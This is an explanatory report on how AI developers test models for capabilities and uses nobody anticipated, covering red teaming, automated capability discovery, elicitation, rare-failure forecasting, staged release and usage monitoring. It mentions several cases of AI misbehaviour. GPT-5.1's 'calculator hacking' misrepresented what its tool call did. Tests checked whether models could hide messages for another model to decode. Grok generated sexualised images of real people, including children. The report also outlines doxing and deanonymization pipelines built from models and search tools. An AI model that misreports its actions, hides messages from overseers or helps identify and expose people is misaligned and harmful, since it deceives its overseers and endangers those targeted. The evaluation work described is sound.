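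For hacking tests, the obvious precaution is to keep the agents on a closed network whenever the filters are off. If a test needs the live internet, someone should watch the outgoing traffic in real time and be able to stop the run. Geolocation tests need much less access. A model can look up a café by searching and opening pages, so the tester can stop it from sending messages, filling in forms or creating accounts without making the test much less realistic.

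### Recorded and simulated websites

Testers can avoid many of these problems by hosting working copies of websites themselves. WebArena, a benchmark for web agents, uses such copies of several kinds of site, including an online shop and collaboration tools. A model can place orders or delete files there without affecting anyone, and the sites don't change unless the testers change them.

This makes results easier to repeat, but they still vary. Opus 4.6 completed 68% of WebArena's tasks on an average attempt, and 74% when it had five attempts and needed only one success, so it completed some tasks on one attempt and failed them on another. Anthropic had also replaced the model that grades some of the answers and rewritten its instructions, so part of any difference from older published scores could come from the grading.

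For research tasks, Wang and colleagues recommend having every agent search the same closed collection of sources. Differences in score would then come from the agents and not their search engines, and the tester could remove leaked answers in advance. GeoGuesser Bench similarly uses an offline copy of Street View to test geolocation. This measures how well models recognise places, but not what they would find by looking up a shop's name.

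A tester could restore some of that by recording the pages that a model opens during a live run and giving later models the same pages. But a better model may try a search that the first one didn't, and it may fail because the recording has no page for that search. Adding more pages helps, though someone still has to guess which ones a future model might open.

Simulated sites are therefore good for testing whether an agent behaves safely while shopping or handling email, because the designer knows which actions matter. They are much less useful for measuring how much a model can learn about a stranger, since that depends on the odd details that happen to be online. Measuring this probably requires volunteers and the live web, with a model that can read pages but not contact anyone.

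## How can testers look for capabilities that nobody has named?

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a rule for scoring the answers, so it can measure only the abilities its writers thought of. A developer could ask o3 a thousand questions about virology without learning that it can recognise a beach in Monterey. Lu, Hu and Clune (2025), in *Automated Capability Discovery via Foundation Model Self-Exploration*, call what benchmark writers don't think to include "unknown unknowns". Writing more benchmarks helps, but each has the same limitation.

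A benchmark score can still be a useful hint. A tester who saw o3's high score on V*, the visual search benchmark, might have asked what else people could do with that skill, but the tester would have had to come up with the ideas. To find unnamed capabilities, a developer needs a way to generate many such ideas and check them before release.

### Experts with open-ended instructions

OpenAI's oldest method is to recruit outside experts and let them explore. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) describes how the company decides which areas matter most, chooses people who know those areas, and gives them a version of the model, an interface and instructions. The red teamers then record their prompts, the model's outputs and how risky they think each output is. OpenAI names the areas and threats in advance for structured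 red teaming, but lets people test whatever they like in exploratory red teaming. An interface like ChatGPT suits exploration better than a form that steers people through set tasks.

This method has found behaviours that OpenAI wasn't measuring, and ordinary tests could then measure them. Red teamers discovered that GPT-4 could encrypt and decrypt text in formats such as Base64, which represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. OpenAI then built tests of whether one model could encrypt or compress a message and another could recover it. Red teamers also found that GPT-4o, which can hold a spoken conversation, sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. A test that checked only the words of the answer would have missed this. OpenAI added safeguards and an automated test that detects when the output departs from the approved voice.

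Red teamers can also find abilities that depend on browsing. OpenAI reports that before the release of deep research, a red teamer used it to identify the social media and communication channels of a group with a history of promoting violence. As with geolocation, the result would look like a good answer to anyone who didn't know why the user wanted it.

Ahmad and colleagues report successes but don't estimate how much their red teamers miss. Red teams probably miss a lot, partly because they are small. OpenAI's report on deep research credits 33 individual red teamers and one organisation, and the company had directed them towards listed areas such as privacy and dangerous advice. Experts also tend to test what they already know about. For GPT-4V, OpenAI describes red-team findings in six areas, including medical advice, disinformation and hateful content. Location-finding is not among the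 six, and OpenAI tested it separately with public datasets.

It also matters when red teamers get the tools, because if they get the full set late, they have little time to find out what the tools do together. Ahmad and colleagues compare four levels of access to a model, and mention tool use only for the last, access to the released product. They note that users already have the product by then. The comparison is only illustrative, though, and OpenAI let red teamers browse in at least one exercise before it broadened the release of deep research.

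An appendix to the same paper suggests questions for red teamers, including where browsing, running code or chaining a model with other systems adds to its abilities in ways that might pose risks, and whether people could use the model to surface private information. OpenAI published these questions in November 2024, five months before it released o3. Anyone who combined the two and tested o3 with a holiday photo could have found its skill in a few minutes. But OpenAI's example for tools was purchases and financial transactions, so a red teamer who followed it closely would have tested for something else.

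Exploration is also expensive, and it becomes harder as models improve. Ahmad and colleagues expect people will need more and more knowledge to judge how risky an answer is. This is less of a problem for geolocation, where the person who took the photo can check the answer, than for, say, a new laboratory method.

### Early access for real users

Ordinary users make requests that an expert might never think to try. OpenAI gave early access to GPT-4V to Be My Eyes, which builds tools for people who are blind or have low vision. Its app used the model to describe photos users took with their phones. According to OpenAI, the pilot began in March 2023 with nearly 200 testers. By September, 16,000 people were asking for an average of 25,000 descriptions a day.

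The larger group was much more likely to reveal rare uses. If one request in 10,000 involved an unexpected ability, 25,000 requests a day would include two or three examples. At the same rate of use, the original 200 testers would have produced about one a month.

The testers reported errors, such as a confident description of an item that wasn't on the menu. They also repeatedly asked what people looked like, including people they met, people in social media posts and themselves, although the product restricted such descriptions. OpenAI responded by designing a way to describe faces without naming anyone. A panel of experts might have listed face description as a privacy risk without realising how much blind users wanted it.

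When OpenAI sampled prompts from the thousand or so other early users of GPT-4V, it wanted in particular to understand three uses it had already named: identifying people, getting medical advice and solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that websites use to keep out automated programs. It counted "where" questions together with requests such as "what" and "who is this?", so we can't tell from its figures how many people wanted a location. To find something unnamed in such data, testers have to read the requests without a list of categories, or have software group similar requests and then look at the unexpected groups.

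Early users also differ from later ones. A stalker is unlikely to join a pilot for blind people, and anyone who knows that the developer is reading the prompts may avoid asking for something harmful. Even willing users can overlook an ability. For example, most people didn't notice that GPT-4o could work out where a photo was taken until o3 made the process visible. The testers of GPT-4V couldn't have discovered the abilities that o3 later gained from cropping pictures and searching the web as it reasoned.

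Developers can combine early access with release by releasing in stages. OpenAI first offered deep research to subscribers of its Pro plan, then used the time before a wider release for more human and automated testing. This lets the developer learn from real requests, but the first customers are using a product that is still being tested. *Chunky Post-Training* (2026), a study of unintended behaviour in language models, observes that developers typically see the full range of failures only after many different people have used the deployed model.

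### One model that invents tasks for another

Lu and colleagues tried to automate the curiosity of those users. Their method, Automated Capability Discovery, uses one model as the "scientist" and another, or a second copy of the same one, as the "subject". It repeats four steps:

1. The scientist sees a random selection of tasks from an archive, which starts with trivial ones such as repeating a greeting.
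2. It proposes a new family of tasks and writes Python code with the instructions and a way to score the answers. It tries the task on the subject and adjusts the difficulty.
3. It compares the proposal with the most similar tasks in the archive and discards it unless it seems interestingly new.
4. The subject attempts the task several times. The program records a capability if the subject succeeds consistently and a failure if it consistently fails.

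If a task has one correct answer, the code checks it. Otherwise GPT-4o grades the response.

Lu and colleagues ran this for 5,000 rounds with GPT-4o in both roles. The scientist kept 1,330 tasks in 25 groups, including puzzles, programming, creative writing and legal interpretation. GPT-4o solved a logic riddle with 17 clues but failed to carry out three simple arithmetic operations in a row. Around 20% of new proposals still passed the novelty check at the end of the run, so the search hadn't run out of tasks. Lu and colleagues put the cost at about 10 cents per task, so the whole search would have cost about $500 even if that applied to all 5,000 proposals.

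The number of tasks depends as much on the scientist as on the subject. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet invented the tasks for GPT-4o, it produced 2,873 in 46 groups, more than twice the earlier 1,330, and they were more abstract and interdisciplinary. The number of tasks is also not the number of separate capabilities, because a model decides what counts as new and may accept several variations on one idea. Lu and colleagues recommend using several scientists, which seems right because each has its own blind spots.

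Human reviewers judged 92.2% of GPT-4o's tasks clear and valid. The automated grader agreed fairly well with human judgements, with an F1 score of 0.86. F1 combines the proportion of passed answers that were correct with the proportion of correct answers that the grader passed. Agreement was worse on very difficult tasks, and the grader tended to pass answers that people thought were wrong. This is a problem when searching for unnamed capabilities, because a surprising new ability is most likely to show up on difficult tasks.

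One of the published successes illustrates the problem. The scientist described a solid object from the front, side and top, and GPT-4o had to work out its shape. Both the question and the answer look wrong, although Lu and colleagues present the answer as surprisingly good spatial reasoning. The object seems to be 7 units high in the front view but 5 in the side view. GPT-4o called it a square pyramid, 3 units high from base to apex but 5 units high in total. A developer who uses this method should therefore have a person check any capability that matters.

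The experiments also used only single text exchanges, and the scientist had instructions not to use the internet, so they couldn't have found geolocation. Besides technical changes, adding images would require a collection of photos with known locations, because the scientist can't invent a real photograph the way it can invent a riddle and its answer. Somebody who supplies such a collection has probably already thought of geolocation.

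*Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models* (Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli, 2025) describes a system that uses a model to divide a chosen domain into many small capabilities. The system then estimates how well the model being tested would do on all of them and tests the ones whose results would be most informative. This saves effort, but the tester still has to choose the domain.

Other researchers have automated the search with images, but they look for weaknesses. *Discovering Failure Modes in Vision–Language Models using RL* (2026) describes a questioner trained to ask a model about pictures until it gets something wrong. *Differences That Matter* (2025) presents a similar auditor, which found weaknesses in two of Google's open models, PaliGemma2 and Gemma3. A questioner rewarded for wrong answers gets nothing for finding a photo that the model locates correctly. Rewarding correct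 answers instead wouldn't work either, because the questioner could ask easy questions. It would have to look for tasks on which the new model succeeds but older models, or most people, fail.

SURF, the search tool introduced in *Chunky Post-Training*, is useful once someone has named a problem. Given a written description of a failure, such as needlessly contradicting the user, it finds many different prompts that cause that failure.

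### Coverage of tool combinations

A tester could also be systematic about the tools themselves. OpenAI lists eight groups of tools for o3 and o4-mini: web browsing, Python, image and file analysis, image generation, canvas (a shared space for editing documents and code), automations, file search and memory. The number of ways to choose k groups out of n is

n! / (k!(n − k)!)

which gives 28 pairs and 56 sets of three. If each group can be on or off, there are 2⁸ = 256 configurations.

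Software engineers have a standard way to handle this kind of growth, called pairwise testing. It relies on the observation that many faults depend on just one setting or on two settings together. So instead of testing every configuration, engineers choose a small set of tests in which every pair of settings appears at least once. For eight tools that are each on or off, six tests are enough:

| Test | Tools switched on |
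|---|---|
| 1 | None |
| 2 | Browsing, Python, image and file analysis, image generation, canvas, automations |
| 3 | Browsing, Python, image and file analysis, file search, memory |
| 4 | Browsing, image generation, canvas, file search, memory |
| 5 | Python, image generation, automations, file search |
| 6 | Image and file analysis, canvas, automations, memory |

Each tool is on in three of the last five tests, and no two tools are on in the same three. Any two sets of three chosen from five must overlap, so every pair of tools is on together in at least one test. Because the sets differ, each tool in a pair is also on in some test where the other is off. Both are off in test 1.

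Running six tests instead of 256 saves a lot of work, but the method works much less well for open-ended requests, because the model may not use both tools when two are switched on. The order and number of calls also matter, as in Willison's session, where o3 made 25 crops before it settled on an answer. Even a chain of five calls, each to one of eight tools, has 8⁵ = 32,768 possible sequences.

The request is an even bigger problem, because a program setting has a short list of possible values, while a user can ask for anything. A tester who turned on browsing and image analysis and then uploaded a hundred invoices would have covered the right pair of tools but learned nothing about what the model can do with holiday photos. Software faults also often cause a crash or an error message, but a new capability may produce only a helpful answer, which nobody will investigate unless they recognize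 that it is unexpected.

The list of pairs is probably more useful as a prompt for human testers. For each of the 28 pairs, a red teamer could ask what someone can do with both tools that they couldn't do with either one alone. For image analysis and browsing, one of the first answers is looking up what is in a photo. At half a day per pair, one person would need about three working weeks.

*A Matter of TASTE* (2026) describes how to automate some of this for agents. It starts from a sequence of tool calls and has a language model write a task that the sequence would solve. A program checks that the calls run, and another agent tries the task with incomplete, unordered hints to check that it is possible. The system then makes the request vaguer or more confusing while keeping the same solution. Starting from the sequence lets testers control which combinations of calls they cover. But every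 task has an intended sequence, whereas users who find a new ability have usually found a sequence that nobody intended. The method therefore suits a simulated shop or booking system better than the live web, where nobody knows in advance which pages will help.

### How much effort brings out a capability

A tester who thinks to ask where a photo was taken may still get a poor answer if the attempt is weak, so the result also depends on elicitation. Testers can improve elicitation with better prompts, more tools or a better scaffold, which is the software around a model that organises its work. For example, a scaffold might ask the model to make a plan and then feed the steps back to it one by one.

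Researchers knew well before o3 how much this could matter. Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023), in *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, compared such improvements by converting them into training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. If a model trained with compute C does as well with an enhancement as an unenhanced model trained with compute C′, then

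compute-equivalent gain = C′ / C.

Toolformer, for instance, gave a model with 6.7 billion parameters (adjustable numbers) a search engine, a calculator and other tools. On some tests it beat GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and had used about 20 times as much training compute, so adding the tools was equivalent to increasing training compute more than 20-fold. WebGPT, a version of GPT-3 trained to use a web browser, had a gain equivalent to more than 13 times the training compute on a question-answering test, and the extra training used about 0.01% as much compute as the original. Most of the enhancements in the survey were equivalent to more than a fivefold increase in training compute, and the extra training typically used less than 1% as much compute as the original.

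Davidson and colleagues ran no experiments of their own and have little confidence in any single estimate. A gain on one test also doesn't mean that the model is better at everything. Still, the low costs mean that many people can attach a new tool to a frontier model, even though only a few companies can afford to train one. Tests that use only the developer's own tools will therefore leave out some that the model will eventually have.

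More recent work shows how much a test can understate the abilities of a model that already has its tools. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, let models work for much longer than usual, with budgets measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. The models could also submit many answers, and a run counted as a success if any of them was correct, except on HealthBench, which gave partial credit for the best answer.

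| Test | Usual budget | New budget | Average gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points |
| SWE-Bench Pro (software engineering) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points |
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points |

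The gains on the two software tests were small partly because the budgets were already large and didn't double. The FrontierMath figure is less reliable than it looks because it comes from only 12 problems and the gain varied widely between models. On a set of 71 hacking puzzles, all ten models tested were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens, so even that very large budget was too small to show how much they could do.

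Repeated attempts also helped more when the model got feedback. On Humanity's Last Exam, they added 25.2 points when the model learned whether each answer was right, and 9.3 points when it didn't. Which figure is more realistic depends on whether the user can recognise a right answer. Someone with a medical question may not be able to, but a hacker knows when a password works, and a stalker can compare a suggested street with the photo. A geolocation test that allows one guess with no feedback could therefore understate what a persistent person would find.

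Changing the scaffold can have an even larger effect. Starace (2026), in *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, tested five models with three scaffolds on questions that require browsing, reading files and several steps of reasoning. On the harder questions, Claude Opus 4.7's accuracy differed between the best and worst scaffolds by 28 percentage points when runs affected by a software bug were excluded, and by 14 points when they were included. The worst scaffold gave the model a browser to operate instead of a search function, so the tools may explain part of the difference. Starace also switched off the models' reasoning modes. He cites an earlier result by Pimpale and colleagues, in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 33% of a set of software problems with little elicitation and 62.2% with a lot.

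This problem may not shrink as models get better at organising their own work. Starace predicted that stronger models would depend less on the scaffold, but his results didn't support this. McFadyen and colleagues found that newer models generally got further with large budgets, solving harder tasks more reliably. Testing this year's model with a budget that was adequate for last year's may therefore miss more of what it can do.

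Putting more effort into a prompt doesn't always help. Goedecke tested a famous o3 prompt on 200 photos and found that it made no difference. A developer has to measure whether an elicitation method works, rather than assume that a longer prompt is better.

### What "lower bound" means

OpenAI calls its test results a lower bound, partly because better elicitation could raise them. In its report on deep research, OpenAI says it aims to test the "worst known case". It adds that people can only build tests for tasks that a person or a model can grade. It concludes that releasing models gradually and watching how people use them is an important way to learn what the models can do.

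A test score is a lower bound on a model's ability only if the successes are genuine, and contamination or a lenient grader can push the score above that ability. Testers who let a model browse and have another model grade its answers need to consider that the score may be too high or too low.

There is also a reasonable objection to the phrase "the model can do at least this much", which is true however little the testers tried. A developer could run a test once with a poor prompt, publish the low score as a lower bound and still be correct. If a user later found that the model could do far more, the developer could point to the disclaimer. *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of academic papers on AI capabilities, argues that a claim about a capability applies only to one test set-up unless it describes how the testers elicited the capability. It cites work by METR on some agent tasks, in which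 better elicitation made more difference than moving to a newer version of the model.

Developers can best respond by keeping the phrase and reporting how hard they tried. McFadyen and colleagues, who call their own simple methods a lower bound, recommend publishing a curve of the score against the compute the model used, along with the tools, the number of attempts and the feedback. If the curve is still rising at the end, readers know the test stopped too early. If it has flattened, the lower bound is probably closer to the model's real limit, at least for that method.

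Even a flat curve can mislead testers, because it only shows the effect of providing more of one thing, and a user may provide something else, such as a map. On HealthBench, giving the models more tokens made almost no difference, but by another measure, letting them submit several answers raised the share of runs with a good answer by about 14 points.

Davidson and colleagues suggest a "safety buffer" to allow for this. The developer adds protections when tests show a capability below the level that would be dangerous, which leaves room for later improvements in tools and scaffolds. This is sensible for hacking and biology, where OpenAI already has thresholds, but a developer can set a buffer only for a capability it has named and measured. OpenAI had no threshold for geolocation when it released o3, so it could not set a buffer for it.

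## How well can tests before release anticipate what users will do?

A developer may fail to anticipate a use because it doesn't know the model has the capability, or because it misjudges who will use a known capability, how often and for what. Searching harder for unknown capabilities doesn't correct misjudgements about use. Scale makes these misjudgements more likely, since a developer tests hundreds or thousands of requests and users then send millions.

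### What a perfect score leaves open

OpenAI tested deep research's privacy safeguards with 255 prompts. The launched version failed about six of them, but suppose, hypothetically, that it had passed them all. If the true failure rate is p, then n independent prompts all pass with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that would still produce a perfect score 5% of the time is the solution of

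(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which is p ≈ 3/n when n is large.

If a model passes n tests with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident only that the true failure rate is below about 3/n. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* recommends this "rule of three" to surgeons and credits it to a 1983 paper by the statistician Hanley. For 255 prompts the limit is 1.2%, or up to about 12,000 failures in a million similar requests, though the true number could be zero. To lower the limit to one in a million, the tester would need three million passes with no failures.

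The 255 prompts all concern personal data, so the 12,000 failures would come from a million requests of that kind, not from a million ordinary chats. The rule also assumes that the prompts are independent and that real requests come from the same distribution, and neither is likely. OpenAI generated 200 of the prompts synthetically, and prompts from one generator tend to resemble each other, so a tester probably learns less from them than from 200 independent prompts.

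Real users also react to what the model does. Someone who wants an address can reword a refused request, split it into parts, or copy a method that worked for somebody else. The failure rate can therefore rise after release even if the model doesn't change. It can also be lower than in the test, because testers often choose difficult prompts.

### Forecasting rare failures from a small test

A test usually gets one answer per prompt and marks it as a pass or a failure. This throws away information, because a prompt that the model refuses today might succeed once in a thousand attempts. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use that information to predict failures in a much larger set of prompts. Their method has four steps:

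1. For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model's answer shows the harmful behaviour.
2. They convert p to a score, ψ = −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. They take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line, log(1/n) = aψ + b, where 1/n is the fraction of prompts that score at least ψ.
4. They extend the line to a larger n. A test of 1,000 prompts shows how dangerous the worst one in 100 and the worst one in 1,000 are, and the line predicts the worst one in 100,000.

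To check the forecasts, the researchers had a model write 100,000 prompts for each of 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They then measured how likely several Claude models were to produce a particular harmful sentence in response to each prompt. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability among 90,000, the forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value 86% of the time.

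Across all the sizes tested, the figure was 72%. The average error was a factor of about 50 (1.7 orders of magnitude), so some of the remaining forecasts must have been very far off. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. This is a real advantage because forecasts that are too low give false reassurance.

Jones and colleagues also show that the total risk can be high when no single prompt is dangerous. For example, if users send 10,000 prompts and each has a one in 10,000 chance of producing a harmful answer, the chance of at least one such answer is

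1 − (1 − 0.0001)¹⁰'⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 63%.

The method has the same weakness as the rule of three, because it assumes that test prompts and real ones come from the same distribution. Jones and colleagues acknowledge that attackers may adapt and that people may use models in new settings. Their experiments extrapolated to sets at most a thousand times the size of the test, and a popular product would require extrapolating much further.

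The tester also has to specify the behaviour in advance and have a way to recognise it. A developer could use the method to estimate how often o3 would reveal someone's home address, but only if they had thought to test for that. They couldn't have used it to predict that thousands of people would start uploading selfies because they had seen others do it.

### Smart glasses joined to face search

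In 2024 two Harvard students, AnhPhu Nguyen and Caine Ardayfio, built a system called I-XRAY that could identify strangers on the street. According to 404 Media's *Someone Put Facial Recognition Tech onto Meta's Smart Glasses*, it automatically found a person's name, phone number and home address from their face.

Laptop Mag's *Are my Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses spying on me?* describes how the glasses streamed video to Instagram and a program captured pictures of faces from the stream. The program sent these pictures to a face search engine such as PimEyes, which looks for other pictures of the same person on the web. A language model then read the matching pages and pulled out details such as the person's name and occupation, which the program used for a further search.

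In I-XRAY, the language model extracted names from web pages, which is a very common request. Engadget's *Students used Meta's smart glasses to automatically dox strangers via Instagram streams* points out that many other cameras would have worked in place of the glasses. I-XRAY made an existing capability faster and much less conspicuous, so it is a case of easier access rather than a new capability.

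It is unclear whether Meta had tested its glasses for this kind of use. No single company made the whole system, so none would naturally have tested it. The language model's developer could have run the standard test of whether a model refuses to name people in photos, as OpenAI did for GPT-4V and o3. The model could have scored perfectly and still worked in I-XRAY, because the face search engine recognised the faces.

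People had foreseen the danger, though. 404 Media says big technology companies had refused to release a tool like I-XRAY because of the risks, but two students assembled one from separate products. They kept it private and, as the Harvard Library Innovation Lab explains, published advice on how people could remove themselves from the databases it used. PimEyes banned their accounts, according to Biometric Update's *PimEyes says Meta glasses integration could have 'irreversible consequences'*. The ban stopped the students from using one component, but somebody else could build the same system with another search engine.

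### Grok's image editing on X

In late 2025 and early 2026, users of the social network X asked its chatbot, Grok, to alter photos of real people, including children, so that they appeared undressed or in sexualised poses. Holyrood reports an estimate by the Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, that Grok made about three million sexualised images in the 11 days from the launch of the image feature on 29 December to 8 January. The estimate includes about 23,000 sexualised images of children, or one every 41 seconds.

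The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) cites researchers who told Bloomberg that users were generating up to 6,700 undressed images an hour. The CCDH's estimate is higher, averaging more than 11,000 an hour, probably because "sexualised" covers more than "undressed". A third group, AI Forensics, studied 50,000 posts that mentioned Grok, and Computer Weekly reports that 53% of the images the group found showed people in "minimal attire". All three counts suggest that generating such images was a common use of the feature.

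The capability wasn't new. Taylor Wessing says people seem to have used Grok like this for some time, and that a "spicy mode" for images and video was reportedly responsible for the surge. Making the requests on X itself probably contributed too, because other users could see what to type from each public result. The main change was again in access, but this time the company that made it also controlled the model and the social network.

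A safeguard test could easily have found the problem. Taylor Wessing writes that Grok's image generator, unlike its competitors, appears not to have had safeguards against making intimate images. If even half of such requests succeeded, a test of ten requests would miss the problem less than once in a thousand times. X and xAI, which develops Grok, may not have run such a test, may have known the result but misjudged how many people would make these requests, or may have accepted the risk.

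Public evidence doesn't settle which of these happened. Vergnolle's *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2026) reports that X's three annual risk reports to the European Union never assessed Grok. These reports cover risks from the whole platform, so xAI may have tested the model separately. SCL's *Ofcom launches investigation into X over Grok sexualised imagery* (2026) reports that Britain's online safety regulator is investigating whether X updated its risk assessment before making significant changes to its service.

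That regulator, Ofcom (2026), contacted X on 5 January and opened a formal investigation a week later. X limited image generation to paying users on 9 January and announced on 14 January that Grok would no longer edit images of real people to show them in revealing clothing.

The restrictions were incomplete. Reuters found that Grok still made sexualised images of people even when users said the subjects hadn't consented, according to CNA's *UK media regulator says concerns persist over X's handling of illegal content*. By October, Ofcom had gathered its evidence but hadn't decided whether X had broken the law. The EU's ban on AI systems that make sexually explicit images of real people without their consent took effect in December 2026, nearly a year after the surge.

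### Linking anonymous accounts to people

The third case comes from researchers, not from users of a product. In *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs*, Lermen, Swanson and colleagues (2026) tested whether models with web search could identify the person behind an online account. They chose 338 users of the discussion site Hacker News who had linked to their LinkedIn profiles, so that the models' answers could be checked. They summarised each person's posts, removed names and other direct identifiers, and gave the summary to an AI agent.

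The agent correctly identified 226 of the 338 people, or 67%, and named the wrong person 25 times. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4, so a correct identification cost about $1.50 to $6. The researchers estimate that a human investigator could need hours for the same work.

These people were easier to find than most because someone who links to a LinkedIn profile isn't trying very hard to stay anonymous. Removing the direct identifiers doesn't fully correct for that. In another test, the researchers used partly redacted interviews with scientists that Anthropic had conducted and published. The agent seemed to identify 9 of 33 scientists, but the researchers had no confirmed answers to check against.

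To study more accounts, the researchers built a fixed procedure in which models extract details from posts, find similar profiles, compare the best candidates and estimate how confident they are. It matched 45.1% of Hacker News accounts to the right LinkedIn profile, and 99% of the matches it proposed were correct. An older statistical method matched 0.1% at the same level of accuracy.

In practice, many anonymous accounts have no matching profile, which makes wrong answers more likely. The researchers therefore simulated a case in which only one account in 10,000 had a match among the candidates. They estimated that the procedure could still find about 9% of the matches while getting 90% of its answers right. For this estimate, they matched two halves of each Reddit user's history, so the figure may be too high for people who use their separate accounts in different ways.

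Whether this capability is new depends on whether the models are compared with people or with earlier software. Lermen and colleagues say that the models use the same clues a skilled investigator would, and that the main change is the lower cost. But earlier software could hardly do the task from ordinary posts, so a developer in 2024 could reasonably have thought that only a determined human could do it.

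The closest published test by a developer is the privacy test that OpenAI ran on deep research a year earlier, but it didn't measure how many people the model could identify.

Lermen and colleagues doubt that companies can reliably detect and block their procedure, because it consists of requests to summarise, search and rank, each of which looks harmless.

### Releasing to a few users first

All three cases depended on abilities that some people already had. Tests of the model alone would have missed much of what mattered, such as who had access, what other products those people had and how little effort the task took. Developers can learn these things only from people using the product, and a staged release lets developers start with fewer users.

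How well a staged release reveals a harmful use depends mostly on how common that use is. Based on the Center for Countering Digital Hate's estimate, if X had first given Grok's image feature to 1% of its users, and they had behaved like the rest, they would have made about 2,700 sexualised images a day. Anyone checking the results would have noticed within hours. But if a harmful use occurs once in a million requests, a first stage of 100,000 requests has only about a 10% chance of including it.

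As in a pilot, the first users may also differ from later ones, and a staged release of one product reveals little about how people will combine it with other companies' products. I-XRAY's builders combined tools that were already available, so there was no single launch at which anyone could have watched for that combination.

### Looking for patterns in real conversations

After release, the developer has a record of what people ask for, but it is too long to read and much of it is private. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes Anthropic's system for finding patterns in conversations with its Claude models. A model summarises each conversation, leaving out private details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model gives each group a title and description. Analysts can browse the groups without deciding in advance what to look for.

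In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, the system reconstructed the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Analysing 100,000 conversations cost about $49, so a large developer could afford to do it often.

Clio, Anthropic's system for analyzing usage, has found abuse that could not be seen in single conversations. In one case, many accounts asked for search keywords on the same topic. Each request was harmless on its own, but the accounts belonged to a network producing spam, and Anthropic removed it. Clio also showed that Anthropic's automatic filters had wrongly flagged the combat statistics of Dungeons & Dragons characters as harmful and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text.

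Anthropic used Clio after giving Claude the ability to operate a computer in October 2024, because it didn't expect to have anticipated every risk. Tamkin and colleagues say the results helped the company improve its safeguards and act against some accounts. The spam network is stronger evidence that Clio can find unexpected uses of a new tool, because they don't give an example of a computer-related use that surprised them.

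Clio needs many similar conversations to form a group, so it would probably have spotted the o3 trend but could easily miss a single stalker. It also can't reliably identify a user's intent. Someone looking for a former partner may upload the same kind of photo, with the same question, as someone playing a game. The published analyses leave out business customers and people who use Claude through its API, which someone would likely use to build a system like I-XRAY. Safety investigations cover some of that traffic, but not traffic from customers whose agreements prevent Anthropic from keeping their data.

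Stronger privacy protection can make rare uses harder to find. For ordinary analyses, Clio discards groups with few accounts or conversations, which removes rare uses along with details that might identify someone. Anthropic drops that rule for safety work and lets a small number of authorised staff trace the results to accounts. Even the protected summaries may leak private information, and *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker might extract it.

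### Replaying old requests to a new model

Developers can also use past conversations to test the next model before release. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI does this. Researchers take real conversations with an older model, remove information that identifies the user, and cut each conversation off just after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply, and other models check the replies for known and new kinds of misbehaviour. After release, the researchers can compare their predictions with what happened.

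One study of about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026 tested a method for predicting how often models misbehave after release. Where the rate of a misbehaviour changed by at least half, the method correctly predicted whether it would rise or fall 84% of the time. On the types of harmful content that OpenAI also tests with deliberately difficult prompts, the method was right 92% of the time, compared with 54% for the difficult prompts. The predicted rates were usually within a factor of two to five of the real ones.

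For GPT-5.4, however, the simpler forecast that each rate would stay the same as for the previous model was about as accurate overall as the replay method. The replay method did better mainly when a rate changed substantially, which is when a developer most needs a warning.

Replaying old conversations to a new model can reveal problems nobody has named. OpenAI discovered "calculator hacking" in GPT-5.1, where the model used its web browser to do a sum but behaved as if it had searched for information. When Williams and colleagues later replayed old conversations to GPT-5.1, their automated check found this behaviour. The result is encouraging, but it covers only one fairly common behaviour that they already knew about.

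For GPT-5.4, the researchers predicted 1.7 cases of the same problem per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times higher. They attribute most of the error to differences between the test software and the real product. Such differences are a particular concern for models with tools, because small differences in how a tool works can change what the model does with it.

Williams and colleagues have made progress in simulating coding agents' sessions by having a language model imitate the tools' responses. When this model was given the original conversation, the code files and examples of past responses, another model could no longer tell the simulated sessions from real ones. Imitating the web during a search for information about a stranger would be much harder, since the useful page might be one that no earlier model had opened.

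The replay method would probably also have missed o3's skill with photographs. It excludes conversations with file attachments, which presumably removes most uploaded photos, and its checks look for misbehaviour rather than new abilities. Old conversations also reflect what people thought older models could do. Williams and colleagues warn that their results don't show the method would work after a sudden change in what a model can do, such as the addition of a new tool.

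### Reports from outsiders

Journalists, researchers and ordinary users found all three cases above and the o3 trend. There are many of them, they combine products from different companies, and they can publish without a developer's permission. Public databases collect some of their reports. OECD's *Harvard Students Use Meta Ray-Ban Glasses for AI-Powered Doxing* (2024) records I-XRAY as an incident that harmed people, because the students had tried it on real people without their consent.

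Outsiders can count only the uses they can see. The CCDH and AI Forensics could estimate the scale of the Grok problem because people had posted the images on X. If users had made the same images in private chats, the groups would have had no sample. Likewise, nobody outside OpenAI can count how many people have used ChatGPT to find someone's home.

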